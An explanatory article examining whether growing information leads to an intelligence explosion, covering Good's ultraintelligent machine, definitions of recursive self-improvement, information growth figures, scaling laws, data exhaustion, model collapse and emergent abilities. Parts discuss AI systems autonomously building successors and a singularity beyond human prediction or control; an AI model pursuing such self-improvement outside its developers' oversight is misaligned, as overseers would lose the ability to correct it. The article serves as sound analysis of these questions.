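# Whether an information explosion leads to an intelligence explosion through emergence and recursive self-improvement

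## The claim and its steps

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build even better ones. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century. Some writers now tie it to the information explosion, the rapid growth in the amount of information that people and machines produce, store and transmit. On their account, this information feeds ever larger AI systems, which gain new abilities as they grow, eventually including skill at AI research. They argue that an intelligence explosion must then follow.

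### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

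Most of Good's argument is definition, and he leaves its main assumptions implicit. As the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the design process has to repeat, with each AI building a successor that is better at AI design than itself. Repetition alone does not give an explosion. If the second machine takes one year to design, the third two years and the fourth four, progress slows down even though every machine is better than the last. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not rule this out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in economic terms, arguing that the explosion "may not follow" if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the loop.

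Another, smaller gap is that Good compared the machine with any single person, but large organisations design today's AI systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a higher bar for superintelligence, requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of humans. Running many copies of one machine might close the gap, but that is a further assumption.

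In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge extended Good's idea from a machine to any route to greater-than-human intelligence, including closer links between people and computers, improvements to human biology, and computer networks that might "wake up". He also went beyond intelligence to describe a break in history, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which he expected between 2005 and 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), relying on long-run growth curves and placing the event in 2045.

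Writers have used these terms inconsistently ever since. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process. In mathematics, however, a "singularity" is a point in time at which a growth equation reaches infinity. That is a property of the equation, and Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject expects a real machine to reach infinity. A technological singularity, the hypothetical point past which humans can no longer predict or control what happens, does not require any quantity to become infinite.

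### Five steps from information to explosion

Written out in full, the claim that an information explosion leads to an intelligence explosion has five steps:

1. Information grows.
2. AI developers turn that information into capability.
3. New abilities emerge as AI systems get larger.
4. One of those abilities is the ability to improve AI.
5. Each improvement makes the next one at least as easy.

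Good's argument covers only the last two steps. Each step is a separate factual claim and needs its own evidence. Figures for data storage and network traffic can show that information grows, but not whether AI research gets easier or harder. Older industries show that the first step can hold while the last one fails. According to the economic research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, however much knowledge had already accumulated.

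**From information to capability.** A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a large network of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build one. They first collect text from across the internet, filter it and remove duplicates. In pre-training, the model predicts how passages of text continue, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the model's answers automatically. Finally, developers add other software,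 such as web access and a memory, so that the model can work as an agent that pursues a goal with little supervision.

Information therefore increases capability only through chips, engineering and the right kind of data, and volume alone adds little. Marcus Hutter (2012) gives the limiting case in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, where he points out that a library of every possible book contains no information. In practice, Genewein and colleagues note, model sizes are growing faster than the supply of useful new training text. Developers can make up some of the shortfall with simulations and model-generated data. If they succeed, capability can keep growing after the supply of human writing stops mattering much, which would make an intelligence explosion more plausible but weaken the claim that the information explosion causes it.

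**Emergence.** Emergence is the appearance in a large system of properties that its parts, or smaller versions of it, lack. In AI, an emergent ability is one that appears in larger models but not in smaller ones, and that the smaller models' scores did not predict. The claim depends on this step least, because the later steps need AI to be skilled at AI research, however that skill arises. It might arrive suddenly as models grow, develop slowly and predictably, or result from deliberate training. Model size is also no longer the only source of gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use.

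**Improving AI.** To improve AI, a system would have to do the work of building a leading model. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), divide this work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up the computing infrastructure and overseeing training runs. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. They say most research is incremental: researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. A system might do much of this work well and still be poor at judging which problems matter.

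One product of the work is algorithmic efficiency, which lets a model reach a given level of performance with less computing power. It is one of three things that have driven AI forward. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together, these multiply to a roughly tenfold yearly increase in what they call effective compute. An AI system that took over the researchers' jobs would act most directly on algorithmic efficiency. It could also design better chips, but someone would still have to manufacture them, and factories are harder to speed up than software.

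**Making the next improvement as easy.** The last step separates an explosion from ordinary progress, and "easy" needs a careful definition. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a "recursive gain" positive when a system has helped to build a successor for which the next improvement of similar size takes less work, or for which the same resources produce a bigger improvement. But improvements can come faster even while each one takes more work, if the capacity to do the work grows faster than the amount of work needed.

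Progress accelerates only if the AI systems' research speed grows faster than the work each improvement requires. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the first improvement takes twelve months and that each improvement doubles the amount of research the AI systems can do in a month. If every further improvement needs one and a half times as much work as the one before, progress accelerates, and the next two take nine months and then under seven. If every further improvement needs three times as much work, the next two take eighteen months and then twenty-seven. Progress then slows even though, as in the first case, AI does all the research and every system is better than its predecessor.

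### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Arguments about the last two steps often go wrong because people use "recursive self-improvement" for different things. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found that everyone uses the term to mean some feedback from the capabilities of AI models to the improvement of AI models, but people disagree about how much feedback the term requires.

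Some people count any feedback as recursive self-improvement. Whitfill and Cunningham attribute this view to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the online forum LessWrong. Ord's definition is just as broad, and includes cases where humans still do almost all the work or the gains quickly fizzle out.

Others reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the percentage rate of growth itself keeps rising. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, for example, requires in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026) that the loop be closed, that each generation of models bring bigger improvements than the last, and that the loop keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert agrees that models will become central to AI development, but expects friction to break these conditions and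 progress to look more linear than exponential. Someone with a looser definition could accept all of these predictions and still call the process recursive self-improvement.

A third usage requires full autonomy. Favaro and Clark use the term, though not consistently, to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. Cunningham's longer survey of the terminology, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), quotes Clark distinguishing this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the gains compound.

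Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on how it is defined. In the loosest sense it clearly has, since developers have used automated search for years to find better network designs and training settings. In the strictest sense it has not, and Anthropic stated in June 2026, "We are not there yet". Whether the feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress by itself has to be measured, which is hard. Knowing whether a system is autonomous would not settle this, because a fully autonomous system might improve itself at a slowing rate, while progress might accelerate at a company whose staff still chose every research direction.

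Recursive self-improvement is defined here as a loop in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. This definition does not assume that the loop leads to an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who popularised the term, similarly meant an increase in the capacity to improve, beyond better performance at some task. No single program has to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers. It also warns that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself show that the loop is sustained.

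### Inevitable, probable or possible

Writers who accept all five steps can still draw conclusions of very different strength from them, and the evidence they owe differs accordingly.

An intelligence explosion is inevitable only if every step must hold and no outside event, such as a chip shortage, a war or a law, can stop the process. Good applied the word "unquestionably" only to what happens once an ultraintelligent machine exists. He called it no more than "more probable than not" that one would be built in the twentieth century, and none was. Vinge argued that the singularity was inevitable because the economic and military advantages of automation are so large that a country that banned it would merely hand them to somebody else. This argument is about human choices and leaves open whether a singularity is technically possible, as Vinge did when he wrote that "if the technological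 Singularity can happen, it will". The same essay describes a world where it never happens because engineers cannot automate the design work that further hardware progress requires, and the growth curves level off.

Calling an intelligence explosion probable requires at least a rough estimate of the chance that every step happens. That is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If there are five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about one in three. For the whole chain to be more likely than not, each step would need a chance of a little over 87 per cent. Few writers do this calculation. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), instead goes through a list of possible bottlenecks, including investment, hardware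 and the time that experiments take, and argues that none is likely to matter much. This argument works only if the list includes every important bottleneck.

A probability may also apply to one step rather than to the conclusion. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent. This forecast is about the ability to improve AI, and it could come true without any explosion if each successor were harder to build than the one before.

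An intelligence explosion is possible if the mechanism makes sense and no known obstacle blocks any of the steps. Whitfill and Cunningham claim only this possibility in the METR note. They list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, find overwhelming evidence for none of them, and conclude that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Favaro and Clark are more worried and think the present trend is unlikely to stall, but they still write that recursive self-improvement, in their demanding sense of the term, "is not inevitable".

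## What the growth of information shows

The amount of information in the world has grown for centuries, and several research groups have measured how fast. Their figures support the first step of the argument, that information grows, but the next step, that more information makes people or machines more capable, is much less certain. A famous forecast of world population, built on similar reasoning, shows that a growth curve can fit the data well and still be badly misleading.

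### How fast information has grown

In the mid-twentieth century the historian of science Derek de Solla Price counted papers in an early scientific journal and references in a citation index. He found that science doubled in size every 10 to 15 years, as *Growth rates of modern science* (2014) recounts. In a later study with the same title, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four databases of publications and found slower growth of 4.1 per cent a year, or a doubling every 17 years. Price thought the growth curve would eventually flatten into an S because the supply of researchers and money is limited.

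In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), Hilbert and López estimated how much information all the world's devices could handle between 1986 and 2007, from books and vinyl records to hard disks and telephone networks. To make the amounts comparable, they converted everything into bytes, assuming the best available compression. In a 2012 update, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity*, they put stored information at 2.6 exabytes (2.6 billion billion bytes) in 1986 and 309 exabytes in 2007.

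The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates in *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) that fixed networks carried 7,300 exabytes in 2025 and mobile networks carried 1,500. The research company TeleGeography put international internet bandwidth at 2,259 terabits per second in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Международная пропускная способность интернета достигла 2259 Тбит/с* (2026). Larini's *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (2026) cites an estimate by the market research company IDC that the world generated 6.9 petabytes of data per second in 2025, or about 218,000 exabytes over the year.

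| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications, cumulative | Since the start of modern science | 4.1% | 17 years | Bornmann and colleagues |
| Broadcasting | 1986–2007 | 6% | 12 years | Hilbert and López |
| Stored information | 1986–2007 | 23% | 3.3 years | Hilbert and López |
| Two-way telecommunication | 1986–2007 | 28% | 2.8 years | Hilbert and López |
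| General-purpose computing | 1986–2007 | 58% | 1.5 years | Hilbert and López |
| Fixed broadband traffic | 2021–2025 | 16% | 4.7 years | ITU |
| Mobile broadband traffic | 2021–2025 | 19% | 4 years | ITU |
| International internet bandwidth | 2022–2026 | 23% | 3.3 years | ServerNews |
| Data generated | 2025–2029 (forecast) | 25% | 3.1 years | Larini |

This growth is fast but roughly exponential, meaning that the annual percentage increase stays about the same. An intelligence explosion would require that percentage to rise, and there is no sign of that in these series. International bandwidth grew by 23 per cent in 2026, the same as its four-year average. Internet traffic now grows more slowly than telecommunication did before 2007, although the two series measure different things. The growth rate of scientific publishing has changed several times, but Bornmann and colleagues link the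 changes to outside events such as industrialisation and the Second World War.

Much of the volume is also repetition. Hilbert and López chose to measure capacity rather than unique information, so a thousand copies of a film count a thousand times. According to Larini, only about a tenth of the data generated today is original. Most mobile traffic is video, and Telecompaper's *Global mobile data traffic up 22% in Q3* (2026) reports that the equipment maker Ericsson expects video's share to reach 77 per cent by the end of 2026.

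### Information, knowledge and capability

Engineers measure information using a definition the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948. By this definition, a message carries more information the less its receiver could have predicted it. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, and a message the receiver already knew carries none. The amount does not depend on whether the message is meaningful, true or useful.

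The study of Mars shows how information differs from knowledge and capability. In the late sixteenth century the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the planet's position night after night. Nobody could predict those positions well, so each entry carried a good deal of information. A second copy of the tables would have doubled the space they took up but added no information. Johannes Kepler then worked out from the tables that Mars moves round the sun in an ellipse, at a speed that follows a simple rule. This knowledge fitted on a page, and it reduced the information in later observations because astronomers could now predict most of what they would see. Landing a spacecraft on Mars is a capability that depends on Kepler's discovery, but it also took rockets, radio and more than three and a half centuries of other work.

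Science since language models arrived is a modern case of text growing faster than knowledge. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. It used a statistical detector to find authors who had begun writing with a language model, and compared them with similar authors who had not. Adopters' output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, and by 60 per cent on a social science archive.

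The quality of the extra papers is less clear. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers written without a model, but a lower chance for papers written with one. Polished writing was no longer a rough sign of careful work. The study does not establish that the new tools caused researchers to write more, since those who were about to write more may have been the most eager to adopt them.

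*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most earlier trends continued. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became markedly more frequent after 2022. Topic diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics, and in computer science it had been narrowing since well before language models appeared. But the study measures how scientists write and collaborate, so a handful of major discoveries would barely affect its results, and its data end in 2025.

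### The case that volume tends toward intelligence

Kurzweil made the best-known argument that growth in information speeds up further growth. His law of accelerating returns, proposed in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and extended in a 2001 essay, holds that evolutionary systems, including technology, speed up because each stage provides the tools for the next. For example, engineers use existing computers to design the next generation. When one technology approaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, another replaces it. Kurzweil therefore expected the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate in 2000.

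Kurzweil bases the law on a simple mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing speed that a given sum of money buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially.

This argument depends on speed staying proportional to knowledge, however much knowledge already exists. Suppose instead that speed grows only with the square root of knowledge, so that engineers must know four times as much to double it. With constant spending, knowledge then grows with the square of time, and its percentage growth falls every year despite the feedback. Kurzweil's historical charts show that computing became cheaper at a remarkable rate, but not how much research each step took.

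Other writers have focused on connection rather than computing speed. Vinge suggested that computer networks might "wake up" but said little about how. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen described more of a mechanism for the global brain, meaning all the people on Earth together with the technology that connects them. In Heylighen's account, people leave work in a shared medium, such as a web page or an encyclopedia article, which prompts others to improve it, and useful links grow stronger. In the 1990s Heylighen and Johan Bollen tried this on a small experimental web of common English nouns. Their rules strengthened the links readers followed and added shortcuts along the readers' routes, and related words gradually became linked.

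The global brain is a serious idea about collective intelligence, and search engines and online encyclopedias partly support it. The idea relies on selecting and organising links rather than on the volume of information. It also does not imply an explosion, since a network of people and computers can solve problems that no individual could and still improve at a steady pace. Heylighen doubted that a machine could improve rapidly by redesigning itself in isolation, and thought that intelligence depended on contact with the world and with other agents.

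### Falling returns to research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measures research effort, which Kurzweil's picture leaves out, as well as results. The economists treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each researcher achieves. For decades, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies kept hiring more researchers. The economists found the same pattern in crop yields and medicine, and estimated that research productivity in the United States economy as a whole halved about every 13 years.

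These findings depend partly on how progress is measured. The economists use percentages, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion, even though the second increase adds a million times as many transistors. Percentages are still the right measure for the argument about an intelligence explosion, which concerns whether the growth rate rises or falls. The data do not rule out acceleration, since AI could make research effort grow even faster.

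More information can even make it harder for new ideas to gain attention. Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects for *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021). They found that as a field publishes more papers each year, citations concentrate on papers that are already famous, and the list of the most-cited works changes more slowly. They suggest that overloaded readers fall back on familiar work, and that new ideas arrive too quickly for any one of them to get enough attention to displace it.

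Citations are an imperfect measure of ideas, and a stable list of classics might also mean that a mature field has found the right foundations. But if limited attention is the cause, AI could help, since a language model can read far more than any person. As some early evidence for this, Kusumegi and colleagues report that researchers who adopted language models went on to cite works that were on average about four and a half months newer and slightly less cited.

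### The population curve that reached infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a population forecast based on an idea close to the global brain. In most animal populations, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. The three researchers argued that humans are different because they communicate. They reasoned that a larger human population can form larger coalitions, improve its technology and protect itself better, so its growth rate should rise with its size.

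To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The curve is a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes about half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. It reaches infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. Its typical error against the historical estimates was only 7 per cent. The three researchers calculated that, using the figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own uncertainty at about five and a half years.

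The forecast did well for a while. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the forecast and its deadline. It fell behind around 2000. The formula gives more than 26 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people, based on ITU's (2026) estimate that the 6.3 billion internet users make up 76 per cent of the population.

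The growth rate fell below the curve before the total did. By 1987, population had to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year to stay on the curve, but it was growing by about 1.8 per cent, down from a peak of just over 2 per cent in the 1960s. The total was still above the curve only because of growth in earlier decades. Technology curves can mislead in the same way, because a series can stay on or above an accelerating trend for years after the acceleration has ended.

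Models that fit past data well can also make very different forecasts. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that moving the date of infinity more than seventy years later, to about 2100, and raising the exponent to 1.17 also gives a reasonable match to the population data. The same article attributes the forecast's failure to the lack of any limit on resources in the model. Demographers usually explain it instead by people choosing to have fewer children as they became richer, moved to cities, and gained education and contraception. Birth rates fell furthest in countries with plenty of food. The relationship between technology and population had changed, and data from before the change could not have revealed it.

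The economist Michael Kremer turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people produce more ideas, since each person has some chance of inventing something and everyone can use the result. Better technology then feeds more people. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, and population rises to whatever level technology can support, then the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, and the curve is again a hyperbola.

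Kremer tested the model on regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. Under the model, the largest region, made up of Europe, Asia and Africa, should have developed fastest, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By about 1500, their technology and population densities roughly followed this order, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This is better evidence than a single curve, but five regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as size. Estimates of ancient populations are also uncertain. Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that a few separate jumps, such as the arrival of farming and industry, may explain the record as well as one smooth acceleration.

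The slowdown in population growth broke only the second of Kremer's links, in which more ideas lead to more people. Kremer had allowed for this by letting population growth fall at high incomes. More researchers may still produce more ideas. AI could restore the second link in a new form, because developers can turn better technology into more artificial researchers without waiting for children to grow up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI does all AI research, efficiency gains at the present pace would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. The history of population doesn't show whether a larger workforce would more than offset the falling returns that Bloom and colleagues measured.

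### What more text does for a language model

For language models, researchers have measured the link between information and performance directly. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They scored each model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They then fitted a formula, known as a scaling law:

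loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The 1.69 stands for the part of language that no model could predict. The middle term is the error from the model's limited size, and the last term is the error from limited data.

Doubling the data multiplies the last term, the data-limited part of the loss, by 2^−0.28, or 0.82, a cut of about 18 per cent. Chinchilla, the model that the DeepMind team built to test the formula, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The data-limited part of its loss is 0.163. Twice as much text would reduce this to 0.134 and the total loss from 1.94 to 1.91, an improvement of about 1.5 per cent. Halving the data-limited part would take about twelve times as much text.

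The exact exponent is uncertain. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the DeepMind data and estimated it at about 0.37, which means that doubling the data cuts the data-limited error by 22 per cent. On either estimate, each doubling reduces the error by a smaller absolute amount than the one before.

The scaling law can be used to estimate how much the growth of information would improve models. If useful text grew by 16 per cent a year, as fast as fixed broadband traffic, an exponent of 0.28 implies that the data-limited error would fall by about 4 per cent a year. That growth rate is generous, since so much of the traffic is video and repetition. If useful text grew only as fast as scientific publications, the error would fall by about 1 per cent a year. Growth in information is therefore far too slow to drive rapid AI progress by itself. Developers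 made much faster progress by using a rapidly growing share of the text that already existed and by spending far more on computing power.

Loss is also only an indirect measure of capability. The scaling law forecasts how well a model predicts the next token on average, across all sorts of text, but not when the model will be able to debug a program or design an experiment. A small fall in average loss may hide a large gain in one skill.

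### When human text runs out

Developers cannot keep using a larger share of existing text forever. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at their recent rate, developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress.

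These dates have changed before. In 2022, Epoch projected in an earlier version of its study that high-quality text would run out before 2026. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as books and articles for training. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues also showed in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text, after which the benefit of repetition fades.

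Running out of new text would not stop progress suddenly. By the DeepMind formula, going from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens to the full 300 trillion would remove more than three-quarters of the data-limited error, although this is well beyond the formula's tested range. Halving the remaining data-limited error would require about twelve times as much text as people have made available.

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that the main problem is that AI systems use data inefficiently. Today's networks tend to overwrite earlier learning when trained on something new, so developers have to present all the data together. A system that could add knowledge piece by piece would need much less data. Children, for example, learn to speak fluently from well under a billion words, while language models train on trillions, so more efficient learning could take the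 place of more text.

### Training on the output of models

Another way round the shortage is synthetic data, which is training material produced by AI models. A model can write text without limit, but training on that text risks model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text from the one before. Each generation predicted real text less well than the last. Rare facts and phrases disappeared first, and later generations produced narrow, repetitive text. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

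A simpler case shows why this happens. Suppose we take 100 random measurements, calculate their average and spread, and draw 100 new numbers from a bell curve with that average and spread. We then repeat the procedure with the new numbers. A sample tends to miss extreme values, so the measured variance is on average 1 per cent too low each time. Nothing restores the lost extremes, so these small losses accumulate, and after 100 rounds the expected variance is 37 per cent of the original.

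Critics point out that the experiment replaced each generation's data with the next, whereas developers still have the human text and add synthetic text to it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two procedures in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). Errors kept growing with each generation when synthetic data replaced real data, but levelled off when the data accumulated, both in a simple mathematical model and in experiments with language and images. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found that keeping a tenth of the original data made the decline much milder.

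Some disagreement remains. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, finds that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can eventually stop larger training sets from improving a model. Avoiding collapse would also not be enough for an intelligence explosion, which requires models to get better. A model that trains on a mixture of human text and its own unchecked output may only stay as good as it was.

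Checking the output can produce that improvement. A verifier is a procedure that separates good answers from bad ones, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs or a set of tests for code. The model makes many attempts, the verifier picks out those that succeed, and the model trains on them. The verifier adds a judgement about which attempts are right, which the model's raw output lacks. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that even an imperfect verifier could prevent collapse in a numerical problem and in summarising news articles.

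The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated the method on a large scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a model already trained on ordinary text and gave it problems with answers that a computer could check. It rewarded correct answers and showed the model no worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The training itself produced useful data that nobody had written down, which counts against Erden's objection that no model can learn from data that its training set does not contain.

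It is debatable how much of this is new ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues gave models of that period many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. This evidence suggests that training had mostly made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. That is still a practical gain, since a researcher who succeeds at the first attempt gets more done than one who needs two hundred. But it is weaker evidence that models can keep improving without outside information.

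The method also works only where results are easy to check. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helps, whereas a check in biology may require a slow, noisy or expensive experiment. AI research may therefore be one of the fields where the shortage of human text matters least. Its supply of new training data would then depend mainly on how many experiments developers can afford to run, and hardly at all on how fast the rest of the world produces information.

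## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model gets larger, but its score on a particular task sometimes stays no better than guessing across several model sizes and then rises sharply. Researchers call these abilities emergent, a word they took from physics and philosophy. The jumps matter to the argument for an intelligence explosion because skill at AI research might also arrive with little warning.

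### Weak and strong emergence

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could reconstruct the world from them. Large collections of particles have properties that nobody would find by extrapolating from a few. In a superconductor, for example, electric current flows without resistance. Physicists took 30 years to explain this after they knew every law they needed. Anderson thought that each level of organisation needs its own concepts, so chemistry is more than applied physics.

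Such examples can support two different claims, which the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002). A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from lower-level facts, even in principle. It is weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected, given the lower-level principles. Chalmers, who returned to the distinction in a 2006 chapter, considers consciousness the one clear case of strong emergence.

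Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) defines weak emergence in a way that does not depend on what anyone expects. A property is weakly emergent if it follows from a system's rules and starting conditions but can be derived only by simulation. Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, played on a grid of squares that are alive or dead. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive in the previous step, and a living square survives if two or three were. One starting pattern of five living squares, the R pentomino, spreads into a large, changing mass of squares. The only known way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run the rules, and doing so shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

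The argument for a singularity needs weak emergence at most, and may not need even that, since research skill could also grow predictably. A language model is a program, and anyone with its weights and an input can calculate what it will do, so its abilities can in principle be deduced. Strong emergence would also be poor support for a forecast. Bedau calls it "uncomfortably like magic", and if no lower-level fact explains an ability, there is no reason to expect it in the next model. Emergent properties also need not be useful. One example Chalmers discusses is an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users.

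### Where scores left chance level

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave AI its standard definition of an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The paper collected earlier results on several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. In most of the tests, the model received a few solved examples and then a new question, with no further training. The paper measured scale by the number of weights and by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

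| Ability | Model | Weights | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Gaining from step-by-step reasoning on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
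| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

These thresholds differ by a factor of about 28,000 in training compute, so the abilities don't all appear at one model size. Some entries are techniques rather than tasks. For example, asking LaMDA to reason step by step helped only in versions with at least 68 billion weights.

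The last row shows how wrong a forecast can be. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed to identify whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective caused the failure, and suggested a different kind of model. PaLM later succeeded at the task with the same basic design and about eight times as much training compute as the largest GPT-3.

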